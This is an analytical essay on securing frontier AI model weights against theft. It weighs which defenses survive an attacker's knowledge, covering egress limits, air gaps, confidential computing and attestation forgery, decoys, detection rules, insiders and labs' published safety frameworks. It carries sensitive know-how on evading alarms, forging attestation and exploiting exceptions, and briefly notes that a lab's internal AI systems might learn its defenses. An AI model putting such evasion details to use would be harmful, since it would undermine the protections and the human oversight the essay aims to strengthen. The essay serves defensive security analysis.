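The weakness is that several permitted operations may combine to do something forbidden. An enclave might approve one operation that copies part of the model into temporary memory and another that sends that memory's contents out as a result. Each is harmless in normal use, but an intruder who controls the order can run one after the other and export the model piece by piece. Thiergart and colleagues call these composition attacks and say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent them. They think two remedies are promising. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Or engineers could merge several operations into one block and verify that it leaks nothing, which needs no help from the chip maker but may complicate the lab's work.

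Outsiders could look for dangerous combinations of operations without access to the lab's network, using the list of operations and a test copy that contains a worthless model. This makes an interface a better candidate for publication than a network map. Carlini and colleagues found their flaw through an interface open to any paying customer. But even a perfect interface can't stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

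### A cap on outgoing data

A thief who gets past the interface still has to move the file. The time this takes depends on the file's size $S$ and the rate $r$ at which data can leave:

$$t = \frac{S}{r}.$$

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the lab's equipment lets no more than 1 MB per second out of the systems that hold them. A thief needs two million seconds, or about 23 days, to copy them out. If the lab also raises an alarm whenever more than 10 KB per second flows out, avoiding the alarm takes 200 million seconds, or about 6.3 years. By then the model will be obsolete. The lab can publish both limits, because a thief who knows them still can't take the weights any faster without setting off the alarm.

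By contrast, a loose threshold loses some of its value once attackers learn it, as ordinary alarm rules do. If the alarm sounded only above 900 KB per second, a thief who knew this could take the file in under 26 days without setting it off, while one who didn't might go too fast and trigger it.

The thief can also shrink the file. Engineers routinely store a model's numbers with less precision to make it cheaper to run, and going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the size to a quarter, with some loss of quality.

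| What the thief takes | At 1 MB per second | Below 10 KB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full file, 2 TB | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| Reduced copy, 0.5 TB | 6 days | 1.6 years |

A year and a half is uncomfortably short if the thief is patient and the model is still useful at the end. The limit must also apply to the combined data leaving all machines. If it applied to each machine separately, a thief who controlled a hundred machines could send 10 KB per second from each and finish in 23 days.

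The main drawback of a tight limit on outgoing data is that it also restricts customers. Language models write in tokens, fragments of text that take up roughly four bytes each, so 10 KB per second is about 2,500 tokens per second. That is enough for fifty simultaneous conversations at fifty tokens per second each. Even 1 MB per second allows only 5,000 such conversations, far too few for a popular chatbot. The tightest limits are therefore practical only for models that a lab uses mainly internally.

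Thiergart and colleagues have this case in mind, since their standard is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. They want the cap built into hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. To stay under it, the lab could remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or send only a summary of many results. They admit that the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output. They haven't settled on a number for the cap, and leave each lab to set one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

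Anthropic was running a version of this defense in 2025, which it called preliminary and experimental, but it did not say what rate it allowed. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights before somebody noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. Building the controls had already required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect intruders. A lab with a loose cap depends on that kind of detection, because a theft that takes 23 days can still succeed if nobody notices it.

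### Taking the weights off the network

Egress limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a two-terabyte disk is smaller than a phone. Physical isolation protects against this and also removes most network routes. In its strict form, called an air gap, the computers that hold the weights have no connection to any outside network. In 2025, Anthropic thought it might eventually need an air gap and described its egress controls as a step towards one.

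Thiergart and colleagues require an air gap from the start. They put every machine on the protected network in a "Red Zone", a sealed, soundproofed room or building with no windows except where safety codes require them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, so nobody outside can reconstruct data from the equipment's emissions. Staff enter one at a time through two interlocking doors, bring no wireless devices, and are never alone inside.

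An attacker can read almost all of this in advance. The draft takes its rules for rooms from directives that American intelligence agencies apply to their own rooms and post on public websites. The agencies evidently think the rooms stay secure even when spies know the rules, including how thick the walls must be. The directives don't include any particular building's floor plan or guard schedule, and a lab has no reason to publish its own.

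An isolated network still has to take in training data, software and new hardware, and an attacker who can't reach the weights can try to corrupt these instead. In Thiergart and colleagues' design, the lab holds outside data in a separate area until automatic tools have screened it, and people review whatever the tools flag. They concede that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has prepared to compromise a model. This part of the design doesn't meet Kerckhoffs's test, because an attacker who knows the screening tools can practise against them.

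The isolation also restricts how labs can train models. Each Weight Enclave has to stay inside one facility, and enclaves in different places aren't allowed to connect directly, so anything too large for the egress limit travels between them on encrypted disks. Some labs train a single model across several sites, which have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be impossible under their rules, but speculate that some kinds might work with one delivery of disks a day. They also let a company's own security chief certify its Red Zones, and ask whether that certificate would mean much. The same question applies to every defense that outsiders can't audit.

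### Why Apple publishes its server software

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated while a machine processes it, so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. Remote attestation lets an outsider check this by verifying the hardware's signature on a report of the code it is running. Of the six defenses, only this one can depend on publication.

The clearest example protects people's personal data, not model weights. Some of Apple's AI features need larger models than a phone can run, so the phone sends the request to a server, which has to decrypt it to answer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company tries to prove that nobody, including its own staff, can read those requests:

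1. Apple computes a fingerprint of every software release, a short number that would change if anyone altered the software. It enters the fingerprint in a public log, from which nobody can remove an entry undetected.
2. Each server runs only software that Apple has signed for it. A security chip in the server holds the key for decrypting requests and never releases it.
3. A phone with a request receives a list of available servers. It checks each server's signed report and compares the fingerprint in it with the public log.
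4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can open it.

These steps prove which program a server is running, but not that the program deletes the user's data. Somebody has to read the program to check that. Apple therefore publishes the compiled software for every release, along with tools for studying it and a simulated server that researchers can run on a Mac. If Apple kept the software secret, a phone could confirm that the fingerprint was on the list, but nobody outside the company would know what the listed program did.

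Apple has made it easy and worthwhile for outsiders to inspect Private Cloud Compute, and Park and Park expect good-faith researchers to turn up under those conditions. According to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, the largest reward for a flaw is $1 million. However, Apple may wait up to 90 days after logging a release before it publishes the software, so phones can trust a program that no outsider has yet read, although Apple can't later deny having logged it. Apple also publishes only part of the source code, which matters less now that AI models can read compiled programs.

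Apple also plans for attackers with physical access to its servers. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the machine, and an outside observer watches the checks when the machines reach the data centre. The system hides users' identities from the equipment that assigns requests to servers. An attacker who captured one server could read a small share of requests but couldn't choose whose.

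A lab can use attestation to protect its model weights by having its key service release the decryption key only to machines that report approved software. Because the lab is checking its own machines, it already knows which program each fingerprint stands for and can rely on the check without publishing anything, though publication might bring in people who find flaws. Spreading requests over many servers doesn't limit the damage, because each server that runs the model holds all or a large part of the weights, and capturing one could be enough to steal them.

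A lab that runs its model on someone else's computers, or on chips whose inner workings it can't inspect, is in the same position as Apple's customers. It can check a fingerprint, but it depends on another company to say what the fingerprint means.

### Closed firmware and a cheap attack

Many labs run their models on graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA, the first company to sell GPUs with confidential computing. This feature relies on a matching one in the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD. The main processor runs the lab's software in a protected area and agrees on secret keys with the GPU, and the two encrypt the data they send each other. The GPU decrypts the data inside a region of its memory that the host can't read, and it signs a report on its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.

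Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to find out how well this works. NVIDIA has published only overviews and some of the code, so they recorded the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip, added monitoring to the open parts, and compared what they saw with the company's patents. They tested one H100 GPU at a time because their system didn't support protecting several together.

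The researchers found that the chip encrypted the contents of control commands but not most of the accompanying bookkeeping. Someone who controlled the host could follow the progress of commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. Large transfers through one channel took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. With protection on, 99.78 percent of the control settings they tried to read from outside correctly returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value, and NVIDIA has not documented what all of those settings do. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

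Revealing the size or timing of a transfer is much less serious than revealing the weights. The more worrying result is that Gu and colleagues rated the security of the route used by CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use the GPU, as unknown because the code is closed. NVIDIA's design may be sound. A lab that relies on it can confirm that the firmware is what NVIDIA shipped, but not that it would stay secure if an attacker reverse-engineered it. A state can buy the same GPUs and try. Smart card customers also couldn't check whether the cipher was secure before researchers recovered it.

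The other weak point is physical. NVIDIA's protection is meant to withstand someone tapping the connection between processor and GPU, but not sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip package. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) present an attack, first made public in 2025, that goes through the main processor without opening any chip. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it secondhand, they extracted a key that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Intel's own checks rated the machine as fully up to date. The key let them forge attestation reports, and they then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection.

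Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of what its products defend against, and AMD takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last, because Intel has indicated that it can't fix existing processors with an update. The damage from a leaked key of this kind also extends beyond one machine, because a forger can use it to vouch for computers that were never protected. A lab should therefore accept reports only from specific chips that it knows are in guarded rooms. Confidential computing is still useful against a remote hacker, or a cloud administrator who never touches the hardware, but it needs the walls and the two-person rule around it to protect against a bribed technician.

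Apple faces this problem because it now runs some of its service on Google's servers, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak user data, it requires proof from at least two independent vendors, so a forger with one vendor's key should still fail. Apple was still phasing in the full protections during a summer preview, and nobody has published an independent test of the combined system.

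Thiergart and colleagues call for GPUs that protect their own memory without help from the main processor, which NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation doesn't do. They also want tamper protection around every part of the chip where data is unencrypted. They urge labs to press chip makers for these features now because designing them takes years. They also want labs to test a sample of each delivery.

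### Public ciphers or classified equipment

The SL5 draft is public, so the intelligence services it is meant to stop can read it. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to a public catalogue of security measures from NIST, the agency that ran the AES competition, and they invite criticism. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. But the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at the labs falls short of SL5 and that, on the default path, they will probably not get there before AI can automate AI research.

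The draft leaves open whether a public standard for encryption devices is good enough against the attackers it describes, a question that bears directly on Kerckhoffs's principle. If a protected network covers several buildings, the draft requires the lab to encrypt the links between them with devices that meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the public American standard for such devices. The National Security Agency certifies a stricter class, called Type 1, for classified government information, and only the government and its contractors can get it. Some Type 1 devices use classified ciphers, while others use public ones such as AES. Thiergart and colleagues consider Type 1 the higher standard and say it may be preferable if the government cooperates.

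The case for public equipment is strong for the cipher, because the American government trusts AES with top-secret information. Devices fail more often than ciphers do, through faulty software or a tampered part. To address this, the draft calls for two devices from different suppliers on each link, one after the other, a practice taken from an NSA programme for protecting classified data with commercial products. If each device had a 5 percent chance of a flaw that the attacker could use, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be 0.25 percent. The benefit would be much smaller if both suppliers used the same software library or chip.

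The case for classified equipment rests on the draft's assumption that the attacker is years ahead of public research. People trust a public design because public researchers have failed to break it, which is weaker evidence against such an attacker. The NSA may know of attacks that no university has discovered, and can check a device against them. Its equipment also isn't simply security through obscurity if its designers still assume that the Kremlin will get the first unit. But a lab would have to take the NSA's word for the equipment's quality, and a lab in another country might not be able to buy it.

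Public evidence can't settle this, because the attacks that would decide it are secret. The draft does limit the harm from a wrong choice by barring the weights from crossing the links in bulk. An enemy who broke the encryption would read the lab's research traffic, a serious loss, but would not find a copy of the model in it.

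## Which AI lab defenses depend on the attacker not knowing them?

Encryption, two-person approval and air gaps can all fail, so a lab also has to detect intruders who get past them. Most detection methods work better against intruders who don't know about them. An intruder who learns what triggers an alarm can avoid triggering it, whereas learning which cipher the lab uses doesn't help them.

An AI lab's defenses depend on at least six kinds of secret: where its decoys are, the rules that trigger its alarms, its network map and list of suppliers, the names of the staff who can access the model weights, the behaviour that makes it suspect an employee, and the flaws it has found but not yet fixed. These secrets differ in how much they help an attacker, how long they stay secret and how easily the lab can replace them, and those that are easier to replace are more like cryptographic keys.

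### Decoys

A decoy is a fake system, file or credential that a lab places to mislead or reveal an intruder. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) describes three common types. A honeypot is a convincing fake system, often with a tempting weakness, that keeps an intruder busy while defenders watch. Decoy systems are cruder and more numerous, but they imitate real machines well enough to confuse an intruder exploring the network. A honeytoken is a fake item, such as a password or a file, that can sit on a real machine.

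An AI lab might plant decoys, such as a password that opens nothing or a huge file of random numbers where a thief would expect to find weights. Honest employees have no reason to use either, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea back more than twenty years.

An intruder who knows which machines are decoys can avoid them all, but knowing only that some are decoys is much less useful. In a network of 50 real machines and 50 identical-looking decoys, an intruder who picks five at random has about a 3 percent chance of missing every decoy. The list of decoys therefore works like a key. It is short, the lab can replace it by moving the machines and issuing new fake passwords, and the lab doesn't need to hide that the network contains decoys.

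Decoys work only if they look real. In a small experiment in *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021), with participants who weren't professional hackers, honeypots drew more attacks when the researchers hid their telltale features than when they kept the default settings. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI hacking program identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its instructions included specific clues, and in 19 percent without them. A lab that names its decoy product may therefore also reveal which of its systems are fake.

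An attacker can also learn which machines are decoys from the network map. *Perry* (2025) tested decoys on a network modelled on that of Equifax, the American credit bureau that hackers breached in 2017. Layers of decoys caused a 49 percent delay for an attacker who copied the original hackers, but an average delay of 2.5 percent for one who already knew the layout. The value of decoys varied between test networks, so neither figure would apply directly to an AI lab.

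### The Tularosa experiments

Most intruders would know less than the attacker in that test who had the layout. They might have heard that a lab uses decoys but not know where they are. The best evidence on how such a rumour affects attackers comes from an experiment by researchers at the American defence department, Sandia National Laboratories and elsewhere. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design and some early findings, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far the attackers got.

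The participants were professional red teamers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and find weaknesses. The first paper reports 132 participants. The second reports 139 and analyses 123, after excluding two sessions that ran badly and one person who didn't meet the selection criteria. Each participant spent a day working alone to attack a private copy of a simulated company network. The network had 50 real machines, half running Windows and half Linux, and the researchers added 130 user accounts and some staged activity to make it look in use.

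The researchers placed 50 decoys among the real machines for about half of the testers. The decoys responded to scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attack on them failed. Separately, the researchers added the sentence "There may be deception on the network" to the instructions for about half of the testers. This made four groups, including one that was warned but had no decoys on its network.

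All the testers played a hacking group that had a foothold in the network and wanted to learn as much as possible without endangering later operations. The researchers recorded their keystrokes, screens and network traffic, and asked them to report their progress in a chat program. On a second day the researchers changed the conditions to see whether the effects persisted, for instance by adding decoys for the control group and removing them for others. The 2021 results compare the four original groups.

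| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks each reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected attempts per tester to use EternalBlue on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Testers seen downloading valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Valuable files they downloaded | 180 | 63 | 60 | 31 |

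EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the researchers had deliberately left several machines open to it.

The decoys hindered both the testers who had read the warning and those who had not. Every tester who faced decoys set off at least one decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. More than half of the commands in which they typed a machine's address targeted a decoy.

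The decoys still worked after the warning, and testers who had both decoys and a warning did worst on several measures. They set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for those who faced decoys without a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception, and one of those testers later admitted wasting a lot of time on it. With EternalBlue's usual launching program, warned testers targeted an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for unwarned testers. Only one tester in the study correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys and wrote that every machine "seemed like it could be a honeypot".

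Testers who met decoys without a warning tended to blame their tools or their own skills, and repeated attacks that could never work. They saw 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. As many of them called the network secure as insecure, while in the other groups more than twice as many called it insecure as secure. According to a later summary in *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), testers who believed in the deception were also more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration.

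The evidence that decoys work is stronger than the evidence that warning attackers about them makes them work better. Four unwarned testers and two warned ones got files out past the decoys, which is too small a difference to mean much. Overall, six testers who faced decoys got files out, against thirteen who didn't face them, and even that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The warned testers were also half as likely to try logging in to a decoy, 11 of them against 22. The researchers interpret this as slower progress, but the warning might equally have made people more careful about which machines they tried to log in to, which would help a patient thief.

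To test whether a bluff is enough, the researchers showed one group the warning but put no decoys in its network. One member complained that the network was "filled with deception". This group reported fewer successes and took fewer files than the control group, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect. They suspect their simulated network was too tidy, since a real one has broken machines and odd policies that a suspicious intruder could mistake for traps. Unlike a real decoy, a bluff loses all its value once someone reveals it, which makes it security through obscurity in the strict sense.

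The warning was also very vague. In an earlier pilot study, researchers told testers specifically to expect decoy systems, and those testers began more slowly. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect decoys to work less well if the defender reveals the product, its configuration or its place on the network, and the Equifax test suggests that decoys could lose nearly all their effectiveness.

The experiment also differed from a state operation against an AI lab. The testers had one day, while more than half of them normally spend a week or more on a job. They worked alone, no defender responded to the alerts, and they faced no consequences for getting caught. A state could send a team for months, and its members would have strong reasons to avoid anything suspicious. These differences mostly make the results less applicable to a lab, but the decoys were basic, and better ones might have been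 more effective.

In a related experiment, individual computers returned false responses to an attacker's commands. Shade, Rogers and colleagues, in *The Moonraker Study*, found that this deception kept participants from completing a data theft, but none of them knew about it, so the experiment can't show whether it would work on attackers who did. There is even less evidence about AI attackers. *Optional Traps* (2026) says that few studies compare a network that has decoys with an equally well-protected one that doesn't.

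On this evidence, a lab can say publicly that it uses decoys, and perhaps should. But it has to keep secret which machines, files and passwords are fake, and change the decoys often enough that an old list would mislead whoever stole it.

### Alarm rules

A detection rule describes activity that should raise an alarm, such as a login from an unfamiliar country followed by a large download. An intruder who has read the rule can log in through a computer in a familiar country and spread the download over a month. An intruder with a full copy of the rules can also rehearse the attack until it raises no alarm. A loose limit on outbound data has a similar weakness, because a thief who knows the limit can stay below it.

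How much it helps to keep a detection rule secret depends on what the rule looks for. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the things rules look for by how hard they are for an attacker to change, and called the ranking the pyramid of pain. An attacker can rename a program in seconds and switch to a new network address in minutes, so a rule that looks for either is worthless once the attacker knows it. Changing a whole way of working can take weeks. A rule that raises an alarm whenever an unapproved program opens the weight file hardly depends on secrecy, because a thief has to read the file somehow. A thief who knows the rule has to take over the approved program, which is harder.

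Secrecy may also be short-lived. Labs buy much of their detection software, and a state can buy the same product and study the rules that come with it. Rules that a lab writes itself stay secret longer, until an intruder reaches the server that stores them or someone who knows them leaves the lab. The lab can rewrite a rule in hours, but it has no good way to tell when it should, because an intruder who has read the rules is the least likely to trigger them.

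Security teams nonetheless publish many detection rules. Sigma, an open format from 2017, lets them write a rule once and run it on many products, and contributors maintain thousands of rules in a public collection. A bad rule either misses attacks or goes off so often that staff stop looking at it. Publishing a rule exposes both faults sooner, because hundreds of organisations can run it on different networks. A lab that has caught an intruder can also warn the next target by publishing what gave the intruder away.

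A less obvious drawback of secrecy is that defenders can't learn from results that nobody publishes. *Honeyquest* (2024), which measures how tempting different decoys are, needed detailed descriptions of decoys, measurements of how well they worked, and full results from earlier work to check its findings. Only seven earlier works provided most of this, and others often left out details for confidentiality.

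The argument against publishing detection rules is that the most dangerous attackers will read them most carefully. The Tularosa researchers used free community rules for Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, to count attempts to use EternalBlue, and noted that this method missed some attacks by the more skilled or stealthy testers. Public rules are good at catching the many attackers who haven't read them or won't bother to evade them, but a lab that worries about state hackers needs something more.

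Much of the disagreement goes away if the lab separates a detection rule from its local settings. A rule that recognises a known technique is useful to other defenders, and the attackers who use the technique already know about it. The settings, which include the exact threshold, the machines covered and the exceptions, are of little use to anyone outside the lab except an attacker. The exceptions are the most sensitive. If the lab exempts its backup server from the download alarm because the server moves huge files every night, an intruder who knows this will try to send the weights out through that server. Publishing a rule while the lab is using it to follow an intruder will also warn that intruder.

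### Maps, suppliers and names

An intruder is most likely to touch a decoy or set off an alarm while exploring, and a network map lets them skip most of the exploring. The map can also expose decoys that its author left off, because a machine that is on the network but not on the map is probably a trap. A lab can't easily rearrange its network, so the map stays useful for years. The best way to regain secrecy is to change the small parts an intruder would rely on, such as decoys, alarm settings and passwords.

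A list of suppliers helps an attacker reach a lab indirectly. RAND's attack vectors include the services and equipment a lab uses and the vendors that hold its information, and Anthropic's trouble with Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly began with a contractor's access. A lab can't expect to hide its suppliers for long, because suppliers like to advertise well-known customers and job advertisements often name the products new staff will run. Switching suppliers takes months, and the new name would leak in the same ways.

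It makes more sense to limit the damage one bad supplier can do. At their highest security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that a lab buy equipment for each of its compartments through separate channels, because even a state may have corrupted some supply chains without corrupting them all. That protection doesn't depend on hiding the suppliers' names. The details of a single delivery are easier to keep secret, since the secret only has to last until the equipment arrives. A document that Edward Snowden leaked describes how the National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and planted surveillance devices in it. A lab can make that harder by hiding which shipment is its own.

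An attacker who knows which staff can reach the weights knows whom to bribe, threaten, befriend or trick. Their names are hard to keep secret because people in the field sign their papers and describe their jobs on professional networking sites. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have labs review employees' publications, set rules for social media, restrict international travel and require staff to report relationships, all of which staff would notice every day.

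Hiding names also conflicts with keeping the access list short. Two-person approval works much better with ten approvers than with a hundred, but a state that learned all ten names could study each person closely. The short list is still better because it limits access even if the names leak. The lab can renew the secret by rotating the duty, so that last year's list mostly names people who no longer have access. But rotation creates more former approvers, who know how the system worked and may later leave the company.

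### Flaws awaiting repair

A list of flaws that a lab has found but not yet fixed may be more useful to an attacker than any of these. It describes ways in, and the lab's testers have often confirmed that they work. The list is normally in hired testers' reports and the software staff use to track repairs, so those deserve as much protection as the systems they describe.

In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that an intruder had got into its private database of security bugs using a password that an employee had reused on another website. Mozilla believed that the intruder had used one of the flaws to attack Firefox users before the company fixed it. RAND lists exploiting reported but unpatched flaws as a separate attack vector.

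A lab can't renew the secrecy of an unrepaired flaw the way it can move a decoy. It can only repair the flaw, which makes the secret worthless. Keeping quiet in the meantime, as under an embargo, helps only if the repair happens. If a flaw stays on the list for two years, the defense has come to depend permanently on nobody else finding it, and other people now find the same flaws within weeks.

Outside researchers deal with slow companies by setting a deadline. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. A lab could set itself a similar deadline, after which it would have to take the affected system offline or get a senior manager to accept the risk in writing. For flaws it can't repair, such as the weakness in Intel's processors that lets an attacker forge attestation reports, the lab should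 assume that attackers know about them and put other protections around them.

A lab can admit that a problem exists without saying where it is, as Anthropic did in 2025 with the exceptions to its security rules. Outsiders learned that the protection was incomplete, but the disclosure gave thieves very little useful information.

### Two doors and one guard

By randomizing part of its defenses, a lab can make them hard to predict without hiding how they work. Researchers study this in security games, mathematical models in which a defender has too few guards to cover every target and assigns them at random. The attacker knows the probability of each assignment but not which one the defender will use that day.

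In a small example, one guard protects two doors. The attacker can steal something worth 3 behind door A or something worth 1 behind door B, but gets nothing at a guarded door. If the guard always stands at A, an attacker who knows this goes to B and gets 1. If the guard chooses a door by tossing a fair coin each night, an attacker who knows this goes to A, succeeds half the time and gets 1.5 on average. Tossing a fair coin is therefore worse for the defender than always guarding A.

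The guard does better by choosing A more often. Let $q$ be the chance that the guard is at A. The attacker expects to get $3(1-q)$ at A and $q$ at B, and will choose whichever is larger. The guard holds the attacker's best option as low as possible by making the two equal:

$$3(1-q) = q, \qquad q = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

Now the attacker expects 0.75 at either door. Knowing the odds doesn't help, because neither door is better than the other.

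An attacker who learns tonight's draw does benefit, because he can go to the unguarded door. That door yields 1 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, an average of 1.5. The leak doubles the expected loss, but only for one night, because the guard draws again tomorrow. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the policy is the design and the draw is the key.

The defender may even want the attacker to know the odds. Suppose the attacker loses 2 points if caught. The expected gains are then $3(1-q) - 2q$ at A and $q - 2(1-q)$ at B, which are equal at $q = 5/8$. The attacker then expects to lose an eighth of a point at either door, so a rational attacker won't try. The policy can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a version of this method since 2007, with a program choosing the times and places of vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols.

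A draw between two doors is a very weak key, though, because the burglar at door A has a one in four chance of getting in, while someone guessing an encryption key has practically none. A burglar who could try on ten nights without penalty would have a 94 percent chance of getting in at least once. Random patrols therefore work best against what Swire would call a first attack, when a failed attempt ends the attacker's chances.

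Labs can use random checks on data transfers as well as at doors. If a security analyst reviews every outgoing transfer larger than 20 gigabytes, an insider who knows the rule can avoid review by splitting two terabytes of weights into pieces just under the limit. If the analyst also reviews 5 percent of smaller transfers at random, the insider needs more than 100 transfers, and the chance that all of them escape review is at most $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. Knowing the percentage doesn't help the insider. This assumes that the analyst recognises stolen weights, and it wouldn't protect a training recipe that fits into one message, which would escape review 95 percent of the time.

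Random selection can also strengthen two-person approval. Suppose ten employees can request and approve access, and a foreign intelligence service has recruited two of them. If the requester can choose the approver, the two can get in whenever they like. If a computer picks the approver at random from the other nine, their chance is one in nine, and the rest of the time an honest colleague sees a request that makes no sense. This works even if every employee knows about it, provided that nobody can predict or influence the computer's choice, or cancel a request and try again until the right name comes up.

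### The people who already know

Insiders limit how secret any of these defenses can be, because someone has to place the decoys, write the alarm rules and keep the list of flaws. A planted employee starts out knowing much of what an outside hacker would spend months trying to discover. The experts RAND consulted for its first report disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

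Labs try to detect malicious insiders by looking for unusual behaviour. At the third of their five security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include software that analyses how staff use the lab's systems, along with spot checks and the screening of new employees. Someone who knew what the software treats as unusual could copy documents at the same pace as everyone else and keep to normal hours. Governments already publish general lists of warning signs to train managers. The software's thresholds are secret, and a lab can change them easily, but no threshold will catch a person who behaves normally throughout.

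Other checks lose less of their value when staff know about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compulsory holidays and rotation of duties at the fourth level, partly because irregularities tend to surface when a colleague takes over. An employee hiding a copying program in a routine job still has to hand over that job, even if they know the policy in full. If a computer picks the date of the holiday at short notice, the employee also has less time to remove the evidence. Telling staff about the monitoring in general terms may also help, since a warning that colleagues may be watching could deter some people. The Tularosa experiments provide no direct evidence for this because they tested outsiders.

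The number of people who know a secret matters more than how well the lab words its confidentiality agreements. For example, if each person who knows a lab's list of decoys had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it each year, a list known to 20 people would have an 82 percent chance of staying secret for one year and a 37 percent chance of staying secret for five. A list known to 200 people would have only a 13 percent chance of staying secret for one year. A lab can improve these odds by telling fewer people, or by changing the list before a leak becomes too likely.

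Compartments limit how many people know a secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply them to research, and argue that at the fourth level, strict boundaries should confine even a successfully planted employee to a single research area. A lab could divide up knowledge of its defenses in the same way. Network administrators don't need to know which passwords are fake, and if they don't have the list, the traps work on them too. A lab's internal AI systems may also read about its defenses if they have access to the relevant documents.

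Decoys are unlikely to catch the people who manage them, because those people know where they are. Two separate teams could each plant decoys without telling the other where. A disloyal member of one team could then still be caught by the other team's decoys, and could sell only the list of their own team's decoys. Each team would sometimes set off the other's alarms, which would waste some effort.

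## How much do AI labs disclose, and can outsiders check the rest?

A lab has good reason to hide its decoy list, its exceptions and its unrepaired flaws, but a lab that had no decoys and had never looked for flaws would publish just as little about them. Customers, regulators and governments can't tell the two labs apart, so they depend on what each lab chooses to publish and on the people allowed to see the rest.

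### What four labs say about their weights

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that describes which dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and what protections it will add if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that 11 of 12 frameworks covered the security of model weights. Four of the largest developers approached weight security very differently.

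| Lab | What it aims for | Measures it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stopping criminals, corporate spies and many insiders, but not state hackers who single out the company | Ten named controls |
| OpenAI | Safeguards for models with "High" capability, and further ones for "Critical" models | Six areas of practice, such as access management and auditing |
| Google DeepMind | Levels in line with RAND's scale: SL2 for most dangerous abilities, SL3 for models that speed up AI research, SL4 for models that automate it | Left open, because the company expects them to change |
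| Meta | Protection as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" for the riskiest models | Access for a small number of experts |

The Anthropic row is current as of August 2026, and the other rows reflect the frameworks METR compared in December 2025. OpenAI wrote at that time that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so the 2025 list is a poor guide to how OpenAI should now protect that model.

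Meta's wording lets the company weigh security against cost, and outsiders can't tell how it weighed them. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, which give outsiders a more definite standard. But it adds that the whole field must adopt SL4, the level meant to withstand the ordinary operations of leading state hackers.

Anthropic takes a similar position. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for the most dangerous models, but the company says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That argument applies better to pausing training than to security, because a lab that protects its weights also keeps them from rivals. Still, SL4 would slow a lab's research, so a lab that adopted it alone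 would lose ground to its rivals.

A company can be more specific without helping thieves. Amazon's framework names the cipher that protects its model data, AES-256, and the certification level of the hardware that protects the keys. Both disclosures are consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the encryption should stay secure as long as the keys are secret.

Anthropic (2026) has kept a list of planned controls from October 2024 on its policy page, and the list includes decoys, "including fake model weights". The Tularosa experiments suggest that disclosing the decoys does the company little harm and may even waste an intruder's time. Anthropic wrote that it had kept the whole list general to avoid weakening its defenses.

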